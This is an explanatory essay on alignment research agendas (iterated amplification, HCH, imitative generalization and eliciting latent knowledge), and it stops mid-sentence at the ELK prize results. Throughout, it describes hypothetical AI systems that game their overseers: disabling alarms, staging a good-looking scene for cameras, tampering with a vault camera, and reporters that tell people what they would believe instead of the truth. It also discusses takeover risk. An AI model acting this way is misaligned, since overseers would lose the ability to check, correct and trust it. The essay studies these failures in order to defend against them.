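# Alignment Agendas That Looked Like Engineering Until a Missing Step Was Found

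## What is the difference between a blocked alignment plan and one that is hard to carry out?

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of this work is organised into agendas, which are research programmes built around one proposed method. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed three that drew much attention. In iterated amplification, a person judges a model's work with help from copies of the previous model, and the process repeats with each new model. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person pursue goals that it has to infer from what the person does.

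Each of the three agendas seemed for a while to need mainly refinement and scale, but researchers later found that each depended on a step nobody knew how to take. All three try to address the same weakness in how AI systems are ordinarily trained.

### Training on human judgement

A model in training needs a signal that marks good behaviour. A program can supply that signal for chess, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model makes several attempts at a task and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards whatever the second one scores highly.

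Paul Christiano, who worked on this technique at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he liked it partly because it so plainly assumes that the person giving feedback can tell which of two attempts is better. Where that holds, he thought the remaining gains were probably in data efficiency, such as how much human time the training takes, and he doubted that they needed a new idea.

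Judging a proposal is not always easier than producing one. Christiano's example is an infrastructure bill. A person comparing two drafts will struggle to say which would serve the country better, and so will a thousand people. Finding a bill that scores well is easier, because more computing power allows more search, but nobody can trust the scores.

Waiting for results makes an AI system's work somewhat easier to judge. If the system writes someone's emails to a friend, that person can judge each draft on reading it, wait for the reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the friendship grew. Judging later requires less foresight, but it also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate the evidence that person will use.

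Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the same gap with a chess analogy, in which a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the situation is worse. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. He argues that human feedback rewards exactly those faults that people systematically overlook, even when the model is weak, though he grants that it fixes some problems in the short run. He argues by analogy and offers no measurements, but he does identify a drawback that a developer watching only the scores would miss.

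Researchers try to close this gap with scalable oversight, a general term for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Usually an AI system does part of the judging, so the overseer, which supplies the training signal, is a person plus AI assistants. On the AXRP podcast, Christiano described a gradual process in which today's model helps people judge slightly harder questions, their answers train a better model, and that model helps with harder questions still.

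In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (2025) explains why this needs more than extra care from reviewers. People overseeing a system weaker than themselves can read a transcript, find the fault, fix it and check again. Once the work is too complex for them to follow, they have no ground truth to check against. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that models had not yet reached that point. Transcripts were sometimes long enough that AI help in reading them was useful, but people could still understand what the models were doing.

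That makes scalable oversight awkward to test, because researchers have to stage the situation it is meant for. Christiano suggests having lay people train a model on questions only experts can answer, then having the experts grade the result. Alternatively, people who cannot see could train a model to describe pictures.

### Two kinds of unfinished plan

All of these plans are unfinished, and what matters is the kind of thing they still lack.

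Suppose an archive owns a million handwritten letters and wants typed copies. It has to hire staff, choose a format and deal with bad handwriting. The job may take a decade and run out of money, but everyone working on it knows what each step involves. A plan like this is execution-hard, meaning that it needs only labour, money, data and engineering to finish.

Now suppose the same archive wants to translate a crate of clay tablets in a script that nobody can read. The staff can clean and photograph the tablets, catalogue the signs and build a searchable database, all on schedule. But they also have to read the script, and doubling the budget would not give them a method for doing so. This plan is conceptually blocked, which means that it contains at least one necessary step that nobody knows how to carry out even with ample resources. This report calls such a step the missing step.

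As with the tablets, a blocked plan can pass for engineering because most of the work is ordinary, comes first, and goes well. "Translate" is just one line among many at the end of the project plan. Christiano told AXRP that he is wary of research problems that assume some part of an algorithm will work, because so much of the difficulty tends to end up in that part.

The label can also change from "blocked" to "hard". If someone digs up a stone with the same text in a known language, the translation becomes possible with enough work. "Blocked" describes what people know at a given date and doesn't prove that a plan is impossible.

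An execution-hard plan is not necessarily safe. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. But he also thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over because people implemented the methods badly, even though the methods could have worked in principle.

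Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Apollo programme is a very clear case of a plan that is hard to carry out, and P versus NP is plainly blocked. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be about as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but allows that it could come close.

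### Where people and money should go

Another fifty engineers will probably speed up a plan that is hard to carry out. On a blocked plan, they speed up everything except the step that decides whether it works, and the money might do more good paying a few people to try strange ideas that mostly fail. The opposite mistake also does harm, because nobody builds workable safeguards if funders treat them as hopeless.

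Wentworth concludes from this that humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where people can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so extra effort should mostly go to the worlds where trial and error fails. A commenter under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes nearly the opposite view of the facts, arguing that developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers learn from a fallen bridge, so Anthropic should carry on and most other people should work on something else.

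These two disagree about the world, but both assume that the engineering will more or less get done. Christiano worries that it may be done badly, and he counts this among the main arguments against a theoretical project like his own. He still went back to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work would cut the risk of a takeover from 20% to roughly 19.6%. He thinks that reduction easily justifies the effort, and that the safety community undervalues such work. He argues for starting early because, if existing methods do break down, delaying tactics will probably provide months or years, during which emergencies will take up most of people's attention.

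Christiano's estimate of 20–30% is disputed. One reader replied that no current technique has a real chance of scaling, since most of what developers do is reinforcement learning in environments loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano counts this kind of training among the existing methods and thinks it has a better chance than the reader does.

### The worst-case standard and the empirical standard

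Some disputes of this kind are about what AI systems will be like. Others come from people holding a plan to different standards.

Under the worst-case standard, a training method fails if anyone can tell a plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which it produces a badly misaligned or uncompetitive system. An uncompetitive system is so much weaker or more expensive than the unsafe alternative that developers would pass it over. The empirical standard requires only that the method work on the systems people are likely to build.

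ARC turned the worst-case standard into a game between a builder and a breaker. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out a round roughly as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the method might fail, including an account of how the AI system reasons internally.
3. The builder says what the system ought to learn in that case.
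4. The breaker describes something bad that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can attack the case as implausible, ask for more detail and look for contradictions in it.

The breaker has to find another case if the builder's defence holds, and the builder needs another method if it fails. The game can end with a method that the breaker can't defeat on paper and that is ready for experiments. It can also end with a case that defeats every method anyone can think of, which makes people doubt whether the task is possible.

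In a round adapted from an example Christiano gave on AXRP, the builder might propose that an AI system predict a video of the future for each plan it considers, and that people choose the video they like best. The breaker describes a capable system that puts up a pretty village in front of the camera while everything out of shot goes to ruin. The training rewards plans that produce a good video, even if they don't make the world good as the builder wanted. Adding more cameras may well work on the next few generations of systems, which is enough to meet the empirical standard. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with it, because a sophisticated enough system could fool all the cameras together.

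They are this strict mainly because they fear that a method which works on human-level AI will fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. Strictness is also practical, because a researcher with a toy case can go through many ideas without waiting for experimental results.

The word "plausible" is the weak point. Something unforeseen can always go wrong, so a breaker who only had to say that would win every round. In ARC's own game, the breaker has to describe a system that gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question despite knowing better, and be able to add detail on request. How much detail is enough is a matter of taste, and Christiano told AXRP that he is normally fairly lax about it.

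It is also possible that no plan can meet the worst-case standard. In *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021), Christiano put the odds of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work at about 50-50, and he thought most people around him would give lower odds. If no such algorithm exists, every plan counts as blocked under this standard, including any that would have worked in practice.

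So a plan can count as blocked by one standard and as hard to carry out by another. One proposal is to train a model on questions whose answers people already know, in the hope that it will go on answering honestly where they don't. This fails under the worst-case standard because the model might learn to say whatever a person would believe, which would also get a perfect score in training. Yet Christiano and colleagues call the hope plausible on its face. They add that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, and that these would probably have a role in a practical attempt. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the same problem, describes it as unsolved in the worst case and says that the bad situations "may or may not come up in practice". By the empirical standard, then, the proposal is an experiment that still needs to be run.

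### When a plan changes category

Plenty of research plans disappoint people without any missing step coming to light. Three signs together mark a plan as reclassified from execution-hard to conceptually blocked:

- The plan's authors had treated the remaining difficulty as refinement.
- Someone then named a specific obstacle.
- The authors changed their work because of it.

Researchers have not reclassified a plan if they expected the obstacle all along. If they continue the work unchanged, they may have judged that the obstacle matters only in the worst case.

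Iterated amplification is the best example of the third sign. In *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, Christiano recalled that one line of work gave him a clear picture of amplification's limits and then led him to a new research project. He told AXRP that he had gone from years of mostly writing code to staring at whiteboards. He also left OpenAI to start his own centre in that period, so the obstacle may not fully explain the change. The evidence for the first sign is weaker. A summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as "relatively optimistic" about the approach, but he could have been optimistic and still expected serious trouble.

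Debate and assistance games fit this pattern less well. Researchers kept working on both after the obstacles had been identified, largely by trying to repair them. It is also unclear whether the people who proposed assistance games ever thought that getting the model of the human right was a minor detail.

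## How did iterated amplification run into knowledge the overseer cannot reach?

Iterated amplification, which researchers usually shorten to IDA, alternates between distillation and amplification. In amplification, the overseer and copies of the model work on a question as a team. In distillation, a new model learns to do alone what the team did.

### One round of amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI system could learn to imitate people's opinions of such designs, but those opinions may be poor, and evidence about how a design turns out arrives only after ten years or so. One round of IDA would go like this:

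1. The overseer takes the question of which design is better and splits it into smaller ones, such as which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The overseer reads their answers and picks a design. This takes value judgements as well as facts, for instance about which risks the city should accept.
4. Developers train a new model to give the overseer's final answer straight away, from the question alone.
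5. Copies of the new model become the assistants, and the next round begins.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest form of IDA repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

At first the model answers at random and can't help the overseer, so it learns only what the overseer can answer unaided. The overseer can then give it the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those harder questions too. Throughout training, the model learns from answers that the overseer produces with its help, which are always a little better than the answers it can produce alone.

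The team needs to do only slightly better than a single copy. If ten copies together do 10% better, developers still have better work to train on. The copies can also work one after another on tasks that are hard to divide, and they don't have the career concerns or personal conflicts that human teams have to manage.

The safety argument is an induction. The first overseer is a person with human aims. If each team is a suitable overseer for a model slightly smarter than its members, each new model should keep those aims, however long the chain gets. In his preface to a 2018 series of essays on IDA, Christiano based this argument on a few "key hopes" and called the method a research programme still in a preliminary state.

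### HCH, the ideal behind the method

The chain is supposed to approach what Christiano called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In January 2016 he imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit.

Nobody could run the full tree of Hughs. If each Hugh asks ten questions and the tree stops five levels below the top, it already contains 111,111 Hughs. IDA tries to get the same answers without the tree. Training splits questions only one level at a time, and the finished model answers in one go, perhaps by a method that looks nothing like how the overseer would divide the question.

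HCH was the best way Christiano knew to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but from the beginning he had doubts about whether it would be as capable as an ordinary AI system. A practical HCH can't be more capable than the learning algorithm it uses to stand in for Hugh. In 2016 he guessed that a version built on predicting what Hugh would say would probably fall short of that algorithm's full ability, but that a version built on reinforcement learning could probably match it.

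### What the 2018 experiments tested

The 2018 paper tested the procedure on five puzzles with known answers. One puzzle gave the model a table showing where each of 64 items moves in a single shuffle, and asked where a given item would be after, say, 37 shuffles. The model can split this question into parts by working out where the item is after 18 shuffles, then where an item starting from there would be after 18 more, and then looking up the last move.

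A short program did the splitting in place of a human. To call the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate it and used that model to produce the training data. They began with puzzles of size 8 and raised the difficulty, up to size 64, whenever the main model got at least 85% of its training questions right.

| Puzzle | Question | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
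| Repeated shuffle | Where is an item after a given number of shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |

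IDA learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only the thousands of examples of splitting in the table, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that splitting would also be easier to learn than whole tasks in realistic settings.

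This result was useful because it showed that mistakes did not build up enough from level to level to matter. They could have, because the model trains on answers that depend on its own earlier answers.

But no person took part. When OpenAI announced the work, it explained that it had put off including a human because of the complications. The paper also states that its experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In hindsight, it looks more important that every chain of questions ended in a lookup, such as where one item moves in one shuffle, and that the lookup always returned the truth. A patient questioner could therefore reach everything in the puzzles.

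In *Iterated Amplification*, the overview of the 2018 series, Christiano described the method as an outline with several black boxes, and he counted how to fill them among the most important questions in the field. He does not seem to have thought that only engineering was left. One of the black boxes had already been discussed before the series.

### Informed oversight

In 2016, Christiano used an example about art to illustrate what he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer wants an AI system to make original art and rewards it for pictures that look original. The system may copy a picture from somewhere the overseer has never looked. It "knows" about the copying in the sense that copying is how it made the picture, but the overseer sees only the result.

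The entry *Informed oversight* on Arbital, a site that explains alignment ideas, describes the problem as a serious obstacle even when the overseer is smarter than the agent it oversees. Suppose an overseer B wants an agent A to do well by a standard U, and rewards each action y with B's own estimate of U(y). This works if A can't tell where the estimate is wrong, but otherwise A earns more by exploiting the errors than by doing well. B's greater intelligence doesn't prevent this, because B may still lack the one fact that matters about a particular action.

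One reader didn't see why plagiarism deserved so much attention and asked for a case with higher stakes. Christiano offered computer security. In his example, an owner rewards an AI system whenever the network appears not to have been attacked. The system searches for actions that will give the owner that impression and finds that disabling the alarms works.

The reader also asked how the system could come to understand more than an overseer who was supposed to be ahead of it. Christiano pointed to gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. Over a huge amount of data, this leaves the network with whatever ways of reasoning happened to help. The overseer can study the same data for general patterns, but nothing guarantees that explicit study will find everything the network learned.

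An overseer could refuse any action it doesn't understand. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer can't follow. If the overseer refuses, it gives up much of what the system could have done, and less careful developers will get ahead. If it approves the design and waits to see whether the results look good, it is again rewarding the system for appearances. IDA was meant to avoid this choice by making the overseer understand as much as the model does.

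### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define exactly how much the overseer has to know. Let A be the team that answers questions, and let C be any other computation, such as one that trains a neural network and runs it on a new case. A is universal if it is better informed than every possible C. It may use more computing power than C, but ideally only slightly more.

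Most computations don't state any beliefs, so an observer has to attribute beliefs to them. For example, an observer might infer from a chess program's moves how much it believes a pawn is worth. One reader objected that a system's outputs don't determine what it believes, just as they don't determine what it wants. Christiano's definition allows for this by requiring A to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C, though he admitted that "reasonable" was the least formal part of the definition.

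He also had to define "better informed". It can't mean being closer to the truth about everything, because even a person who learns a true fact will sometimes shift the wrong way on some other question. Christiano used trust instead. Write E for the expectations of an onlooker and E₁ for those of A. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what A and C believe,

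E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

An onlooker who hears both A's and C's beliefs still adopts A's. If A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%, the onlooker also puts it at 70%.

Christiano believed that the alignment of IDA largely depends on whether HCH is universal in this sense. If C designs a computer with a hidden back door that would work, a universal team knows about the back door and can give the design a lower rating.

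He then looked for computations that might defeat HCH. In his main cases, C searches for a program that has predicted well in the past and applies it to new questions. Some of these programs are harmless. For example, one might reason from premises like "Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies". HCH can follow the reasoning and come to trust the premises because they explain the past data.

A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation in some sense includes what they are doing, but it describes only atoms. HCH would need what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with statements about people. He hoped that this rule would not be much harder to find than the simulation. HCH could recognise a good one because it would explain other things that people already know about the room.

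Programs that reason in no familiar way are even worse. Christiano imagined one that fills in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule and reads its forecast off one corner. If the forecasts are good, the other numbers probably mean something too, but nobody has explained what they mean. He wrote that he was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about AI systems that design their own successors.

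The team can check how often such a program has been right, and a good record is evidence in its favor. But the record is misleading if something inside the program gives true answers to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. That plan never appears in the output, so a universal team would have to find it some other way.

In 2019 Christiano did not think any of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He preferred to study the idealised versions first, because he did not expect a practical version to succeed where the idealised one failed. The obstacle now had a definition, but it was still unknown whether HCH could overcome it.

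### Where splitting a question fails

In 2020 Christiano described the same difficulty by distinguishing accessible from inaccessible information. He called information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learns to report checkable things will also report it correctly without further training. He called all other information inaccessible. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible, because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be. Similarly, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money its owner really has may not be.

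A model can rely heavily on inaccessible information. Representing what Alice is thinking helps a model predict what she will say, so training on her words will tend to produce such a representation. But that training doesn't teach the model to explain the representation to somebody else.

Christiano later sketched a case in which IDA can't supply that machinery. In this version, which adds some invented detail, developers train a model on an enormous amount of video to predict what a set of cameras will record next. Some of what the cameras record depends on events out of sight, such as the code running on a computer in the corner. Gradient descent in effect tries a vast number of accounts of the world and keeps what predicts well, so the trained model tracks the code.

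An overseer using IDA now wants to know whether an intruder controls that computer.

- The overseer asks what was on the screen each night and when the fan sped up. Each copy of the model watches a few minutes of video and reports. Splitting works well here.
- The overseer asks whether a particular account fits the video, say that the computer runs the payroll and nothing else. Each copy compares the account with one stretch of video, and other copies add up the results. This works too.
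- The overseer asks which account fits best. Now the copies have nowhere to start. There are far too many accounts to go through, and no piece of video small enough for one copy points to the right one.

Splitting a question into smaller ones fails when the model has to search for an account. Gradient descent found one using far more computation than the model can use while answering a question. The search also produced more intermediate results, and more complicated ones, than the trained model could memorise, so distillation can't store them for the next round. This problem could not arise in the 2018 puzzles because the splitting program already contained a method for solving each one.

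Developers could choose not to use the video model, but Christiano assumes that its predictions are economically valuable and that no alternative comes close to matching them. If developers use it for planning, they again risk getting a village that only looks good on camera, this time staged by computers out of view. The assistants can't warn them, because the warning depends on the information that IDA failed to reach.

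Facts that people can't check are dangerous only if people care about them and they are useful in competition. Christiano compared people without these facts to a company that runs entirely on quick tests of things it can measure. Its code decays, its customers lose patience and it stops doing research, because the tests don't measure any of that. Some AI system must also be able to use the hidden facts for long-term goals of its own. He argued that this condition is easier to meet, because people need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going, while a dangerous system can pursue any accessible goal.

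He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution on its own, but he still considered IDA by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said no, he was trying to identify the hard cases, which he expected to be hard for other methods too. Another reader doubted that a method for accessing the information would resolve the problem, because he suspected that any such method would reduce either safety or performance.

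### Imitative generalization, the attempted repair

About a month later, Christiano proposed keeping the enormous search that gradient descent does so well, but changing what it searches for. It would look for notes that help a person predict the data, rather than a network that predicts the data.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains this with photographs of dogs. In a labelled collection, every husky is standing on snow, but in an unlabelled collection, some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". Both rules fit the labelled pictures perfectly. A person would find the pixel rule absurd, and the idea is to use that judgement to choose between the rules.

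The method searches for a text Z, here a guide to dog breeds, that makes the following score as high as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the guide before looking at any pictures. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who assumes the guide is true gives the correct label y to picture x, and the sum runs over the labelled pictures. Since people can't rate every guide the search produces, models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. People then use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new pictures, and a final model, trained to imitate them, labels the rest.

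The person only has to consider one picture or one guide at a time. No one has to find the pattern in millions of examples, the step that IDA could not split up. Because the knowledge reaches the final answers only through the guide, it has to be in a form that people can use. A system that predicts first and explains itself afterwards does not guarantee this, because its explanation may not match the reasoning behind the prediction.

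To hold real knowledge, the guide would have to be the size of a library. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggested that people could consult it with the help of amplification or debate, so IDA would remain part of the new method. He thought the approach might solve the problem of inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles. It introduced serious machine learning problems, but he was glad to exchange a philosophical difficulty for a technical one.

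In July 2020, Christiano saw no specific obstacle that threatened to make amplification and debate fail, though he said this was nowhere near a convincing argument that the approach would work. This was when the remaining work on IDA looked most clearly like engineering, at least provisionally.

The search has no easy way to improve a long text step by step, as gradient descent improves a network. Barnes also doubted that words could efficiently convey everything a network knows about images, let alone how proteins fold. An alternative is to let Z be a neural network with notes on what each part does. Someone then has to make sure the notes are true, because a part that detects snow would score just as well on the labelled pictures if its note said "detects huskies". A later commentary, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, said that more than just some details still needed working out.

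In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo raised another difficulty, that the final model could give catastrophic answers so rarely that they would probably go unnoticed in training. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of answers and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He conceded a more basic problem to another reader. To compete with an ordinary network, Z might have to look much like that network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. He said that making weights readable seemed really hard, and was maybe "just a reframing of the original problem".

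### The counterexample

In 2021 Christiano described a case where the simple version of the method fails even if the search works perfectly. Suppose the best way to predict the data is to simulate the world in terms of atoms. Because the data are a file on a computer in that world, a short instruction for where to look in the simulation is enough to read the file, and the instruction need not mention people, cameras or intruders.

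The score then favours notes that leave those things out. Suppose notes about atoms have a log prior of −300 and predict the data with a log probability of −1,000, for a total of −1,300. Adding a chapter that explains which arrangements of atoms amount to a person or a break-in lowers the log prior to, say, −340, because every added claim could be wrong. The predictions stay the same, because the file was already readable without the chapter, so the total falls to −1,340 and the search drops the chapter, even though it is the one people needed.

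This was the bridge from the 2019 atom simulation. Christiano had hoped then that a bridging hypothesis would prove useful by explaining facts that the low-level account did not, but in the new case the low-level account already explains all the data used in the score.

Following his own rules, Christiano next checked whether the story was consistent, and found that it was not, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a less extreme version of the problem remained. A model has to reason about some things roughly and at a high level, but the terms it uses can still be lower-level than people's, or alien to them. Christiano concluded that this could probably happen, and that he had to improve or replace imitative generalization.

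He called the story exotic and said it partly showed how far he would stretch "plausible". He had no experiment in which a network learned the low-level facts without the bridge, but the worst-case standard did not require one.

### The comment of November 2021

That autumn a newcomer to the field noticed that most of the essays on IDA dated from 2018, and asked the question that gives the thread its title, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

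Christiano replied on 2 November that IDA remained a plausible way to train superhuman systems, although nobody had fully worked it out. He said his work had moved on because inaccessible information limits how capable a model trained with IDA can become, and because the tree of questions can't grow as large as he had once thought, a limit that IDA shares with debate. He had written about some of these issues before 2018, but had not known whether they would force a fundamental change in the algorithm or could be "tweaked around the edges".

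That uncertainty is the best evidence on whether IDA ever looked like engineering. Christiano saw the obstacle early, but for several years he thought small repairs might deal with it. How much was missing became clear only with the definitions of 2019 and 2020 and the failed repair.

The reply also makes it hard to say that he abandoned IDA. He described imitative generalization as "pretty contiguous with IDA", resting on very similar assumptions and limited by HCH in basically the same way. He considered both to be training strategies, not paradigms, each meant to align systems that nobody had known how to align before. AI Impacts had recorded his related view that IDA would probably share subproblems with whatever turned out to matter, even if IDA was not itself the answer.

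Christiano also mentioned recursive reward modelling as a way around the limits. AI assistants help people judge an action after seeing its results, so a model can act on hunches that nobody could have approved in advance. But weaker systems then have to keep a stronger one in check. Christiano thought this might well keep working until long after AI had changed the world, but he was not comfortable relying on it. He called his reluctance a methodological choice of his own and said that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in practice.

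By then his own group was focusing on the cases that imitative generalization could not handle, and it soon published them as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

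## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and how far has work on it got?

ARC published its report on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in December 2021. The task is to get a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot check the answer.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a vault that guards a diamond. The owner can't operate the vault's sensors and machinery, so an AI system does. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, so it may choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

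If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the tampering, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering. This latent knowledge is an ordinary fact that the owner would understand at once if told.

Developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in words. They could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then have to hope that it stays honest in cases that fool people, which can't be used for training because nobody could supply the right answers.

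ARC describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's account of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and gives the matching description. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

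Suppose the owner asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | A crooked photo of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
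| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

The human simulator and the direct translator both get full marks in training, so the score doesn't determine which one gradient descent finds. Human error makes this worse. If people mislabel 12 clips out of 10,000, the simulator copies all 12 mistakes and still gets full marks, while the translator loses 12 points for correct answers. ARC mostly assumed perfect labels, because the problem is hard enough without mistakes.

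Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. They work without one because their game counts only clear failures, such as a model whose answer contradicts a fact that its own accuracy depends on. They thought researchers would already have made a lot of progress if they got as far as arguing over whether a model really knew something.

### Better training data

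The training data could include cases where an onlooker is fooled but somebody else knows the truth. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to trick other people who watch the video. The operator can then label the clip correctly because they set up the trick.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The onlooker checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the onlooker gives the same wrong answer, so training pushes it away from imitating the onlooker.

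The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more patient onlooker, who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter answers correctly about every one of the operator's tricks, but it still fails when the AI system exploits something no human knows, such as a transistor effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

People can learn about transistors, though, so the next proposal uses AI assistants, trained by methods like amplification or debate, to teach the operator new science. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants work as well as anyone could hope. But gradient descent may pick up knowledge with less computation than any process that also explains it to people. A future model that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than one that explains why a particular protein folds as it does. With similar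 amounts of computation, the predictor may then contain knowledge that the operator lacks, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed person the assistants can produce will pass every test that person can set.

Imitative generalization was meant to close this gap, but the account of the world that predicts best may not include diamonds or thieves. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for matching such an account to human concepts. An ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in an account.

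ARC finds it useful to imagine a predictor that represents the world as atoms, but doesn't consider one very likely. It worries far more about messy mismatches, where a network's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than people's and have no short description. It pointed to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but also found a lot they couldn't recognise.

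### Penalties on the reporter

If data can't separate the two reporters, developers could look for another difference between them and add a scoring penalty that favours the honest one.

One candidate is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator, and it probably would if the predictor were small.

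But the human model stays the same size however large the predictor gets. Suppose the human model takes a million lines of code. A translation for a simple predictor might take ten thousand lines, but it could grow to ten million as developers build predictors that describe the world in stranger and more detailed ways. Once the translation is longer than the human model, the penalty favours the human simulator.

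Computation is a more promising candidate. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator can look the answer up. Looking it up also takes a lot of computation when the predictor is huge, since a single answer may depend on very many of the predictor's internal quantities. However, the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

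The counterexample depends on how hard the training questions are. If people can answer them without much difficult inference, the human simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and the direct translator will need more once the predictor is large enough. Adding very hard questions doesn't automatically help, because both reporters would fail equally on some of them, such as questions about an encrypted message in the video. ARC couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that gives the direct translator a lasting advantage, and said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

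A related idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator seems to need the finished video. ARC's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a diamond for ever, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate what the owner will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen, so the human simulator can answer before the direct translator.

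ARC was still hopeful after these results. Its first impression had been that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. After these rounds, it was no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical difficulties with particular methods, and it hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. So ELK, which ARC had developed from the missing step in an earlier plan, also looked for a while like a problem that steady work might solve.

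### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to submit proposals. A proposal could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker needed a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that was either promising enough or required a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives the outcome:

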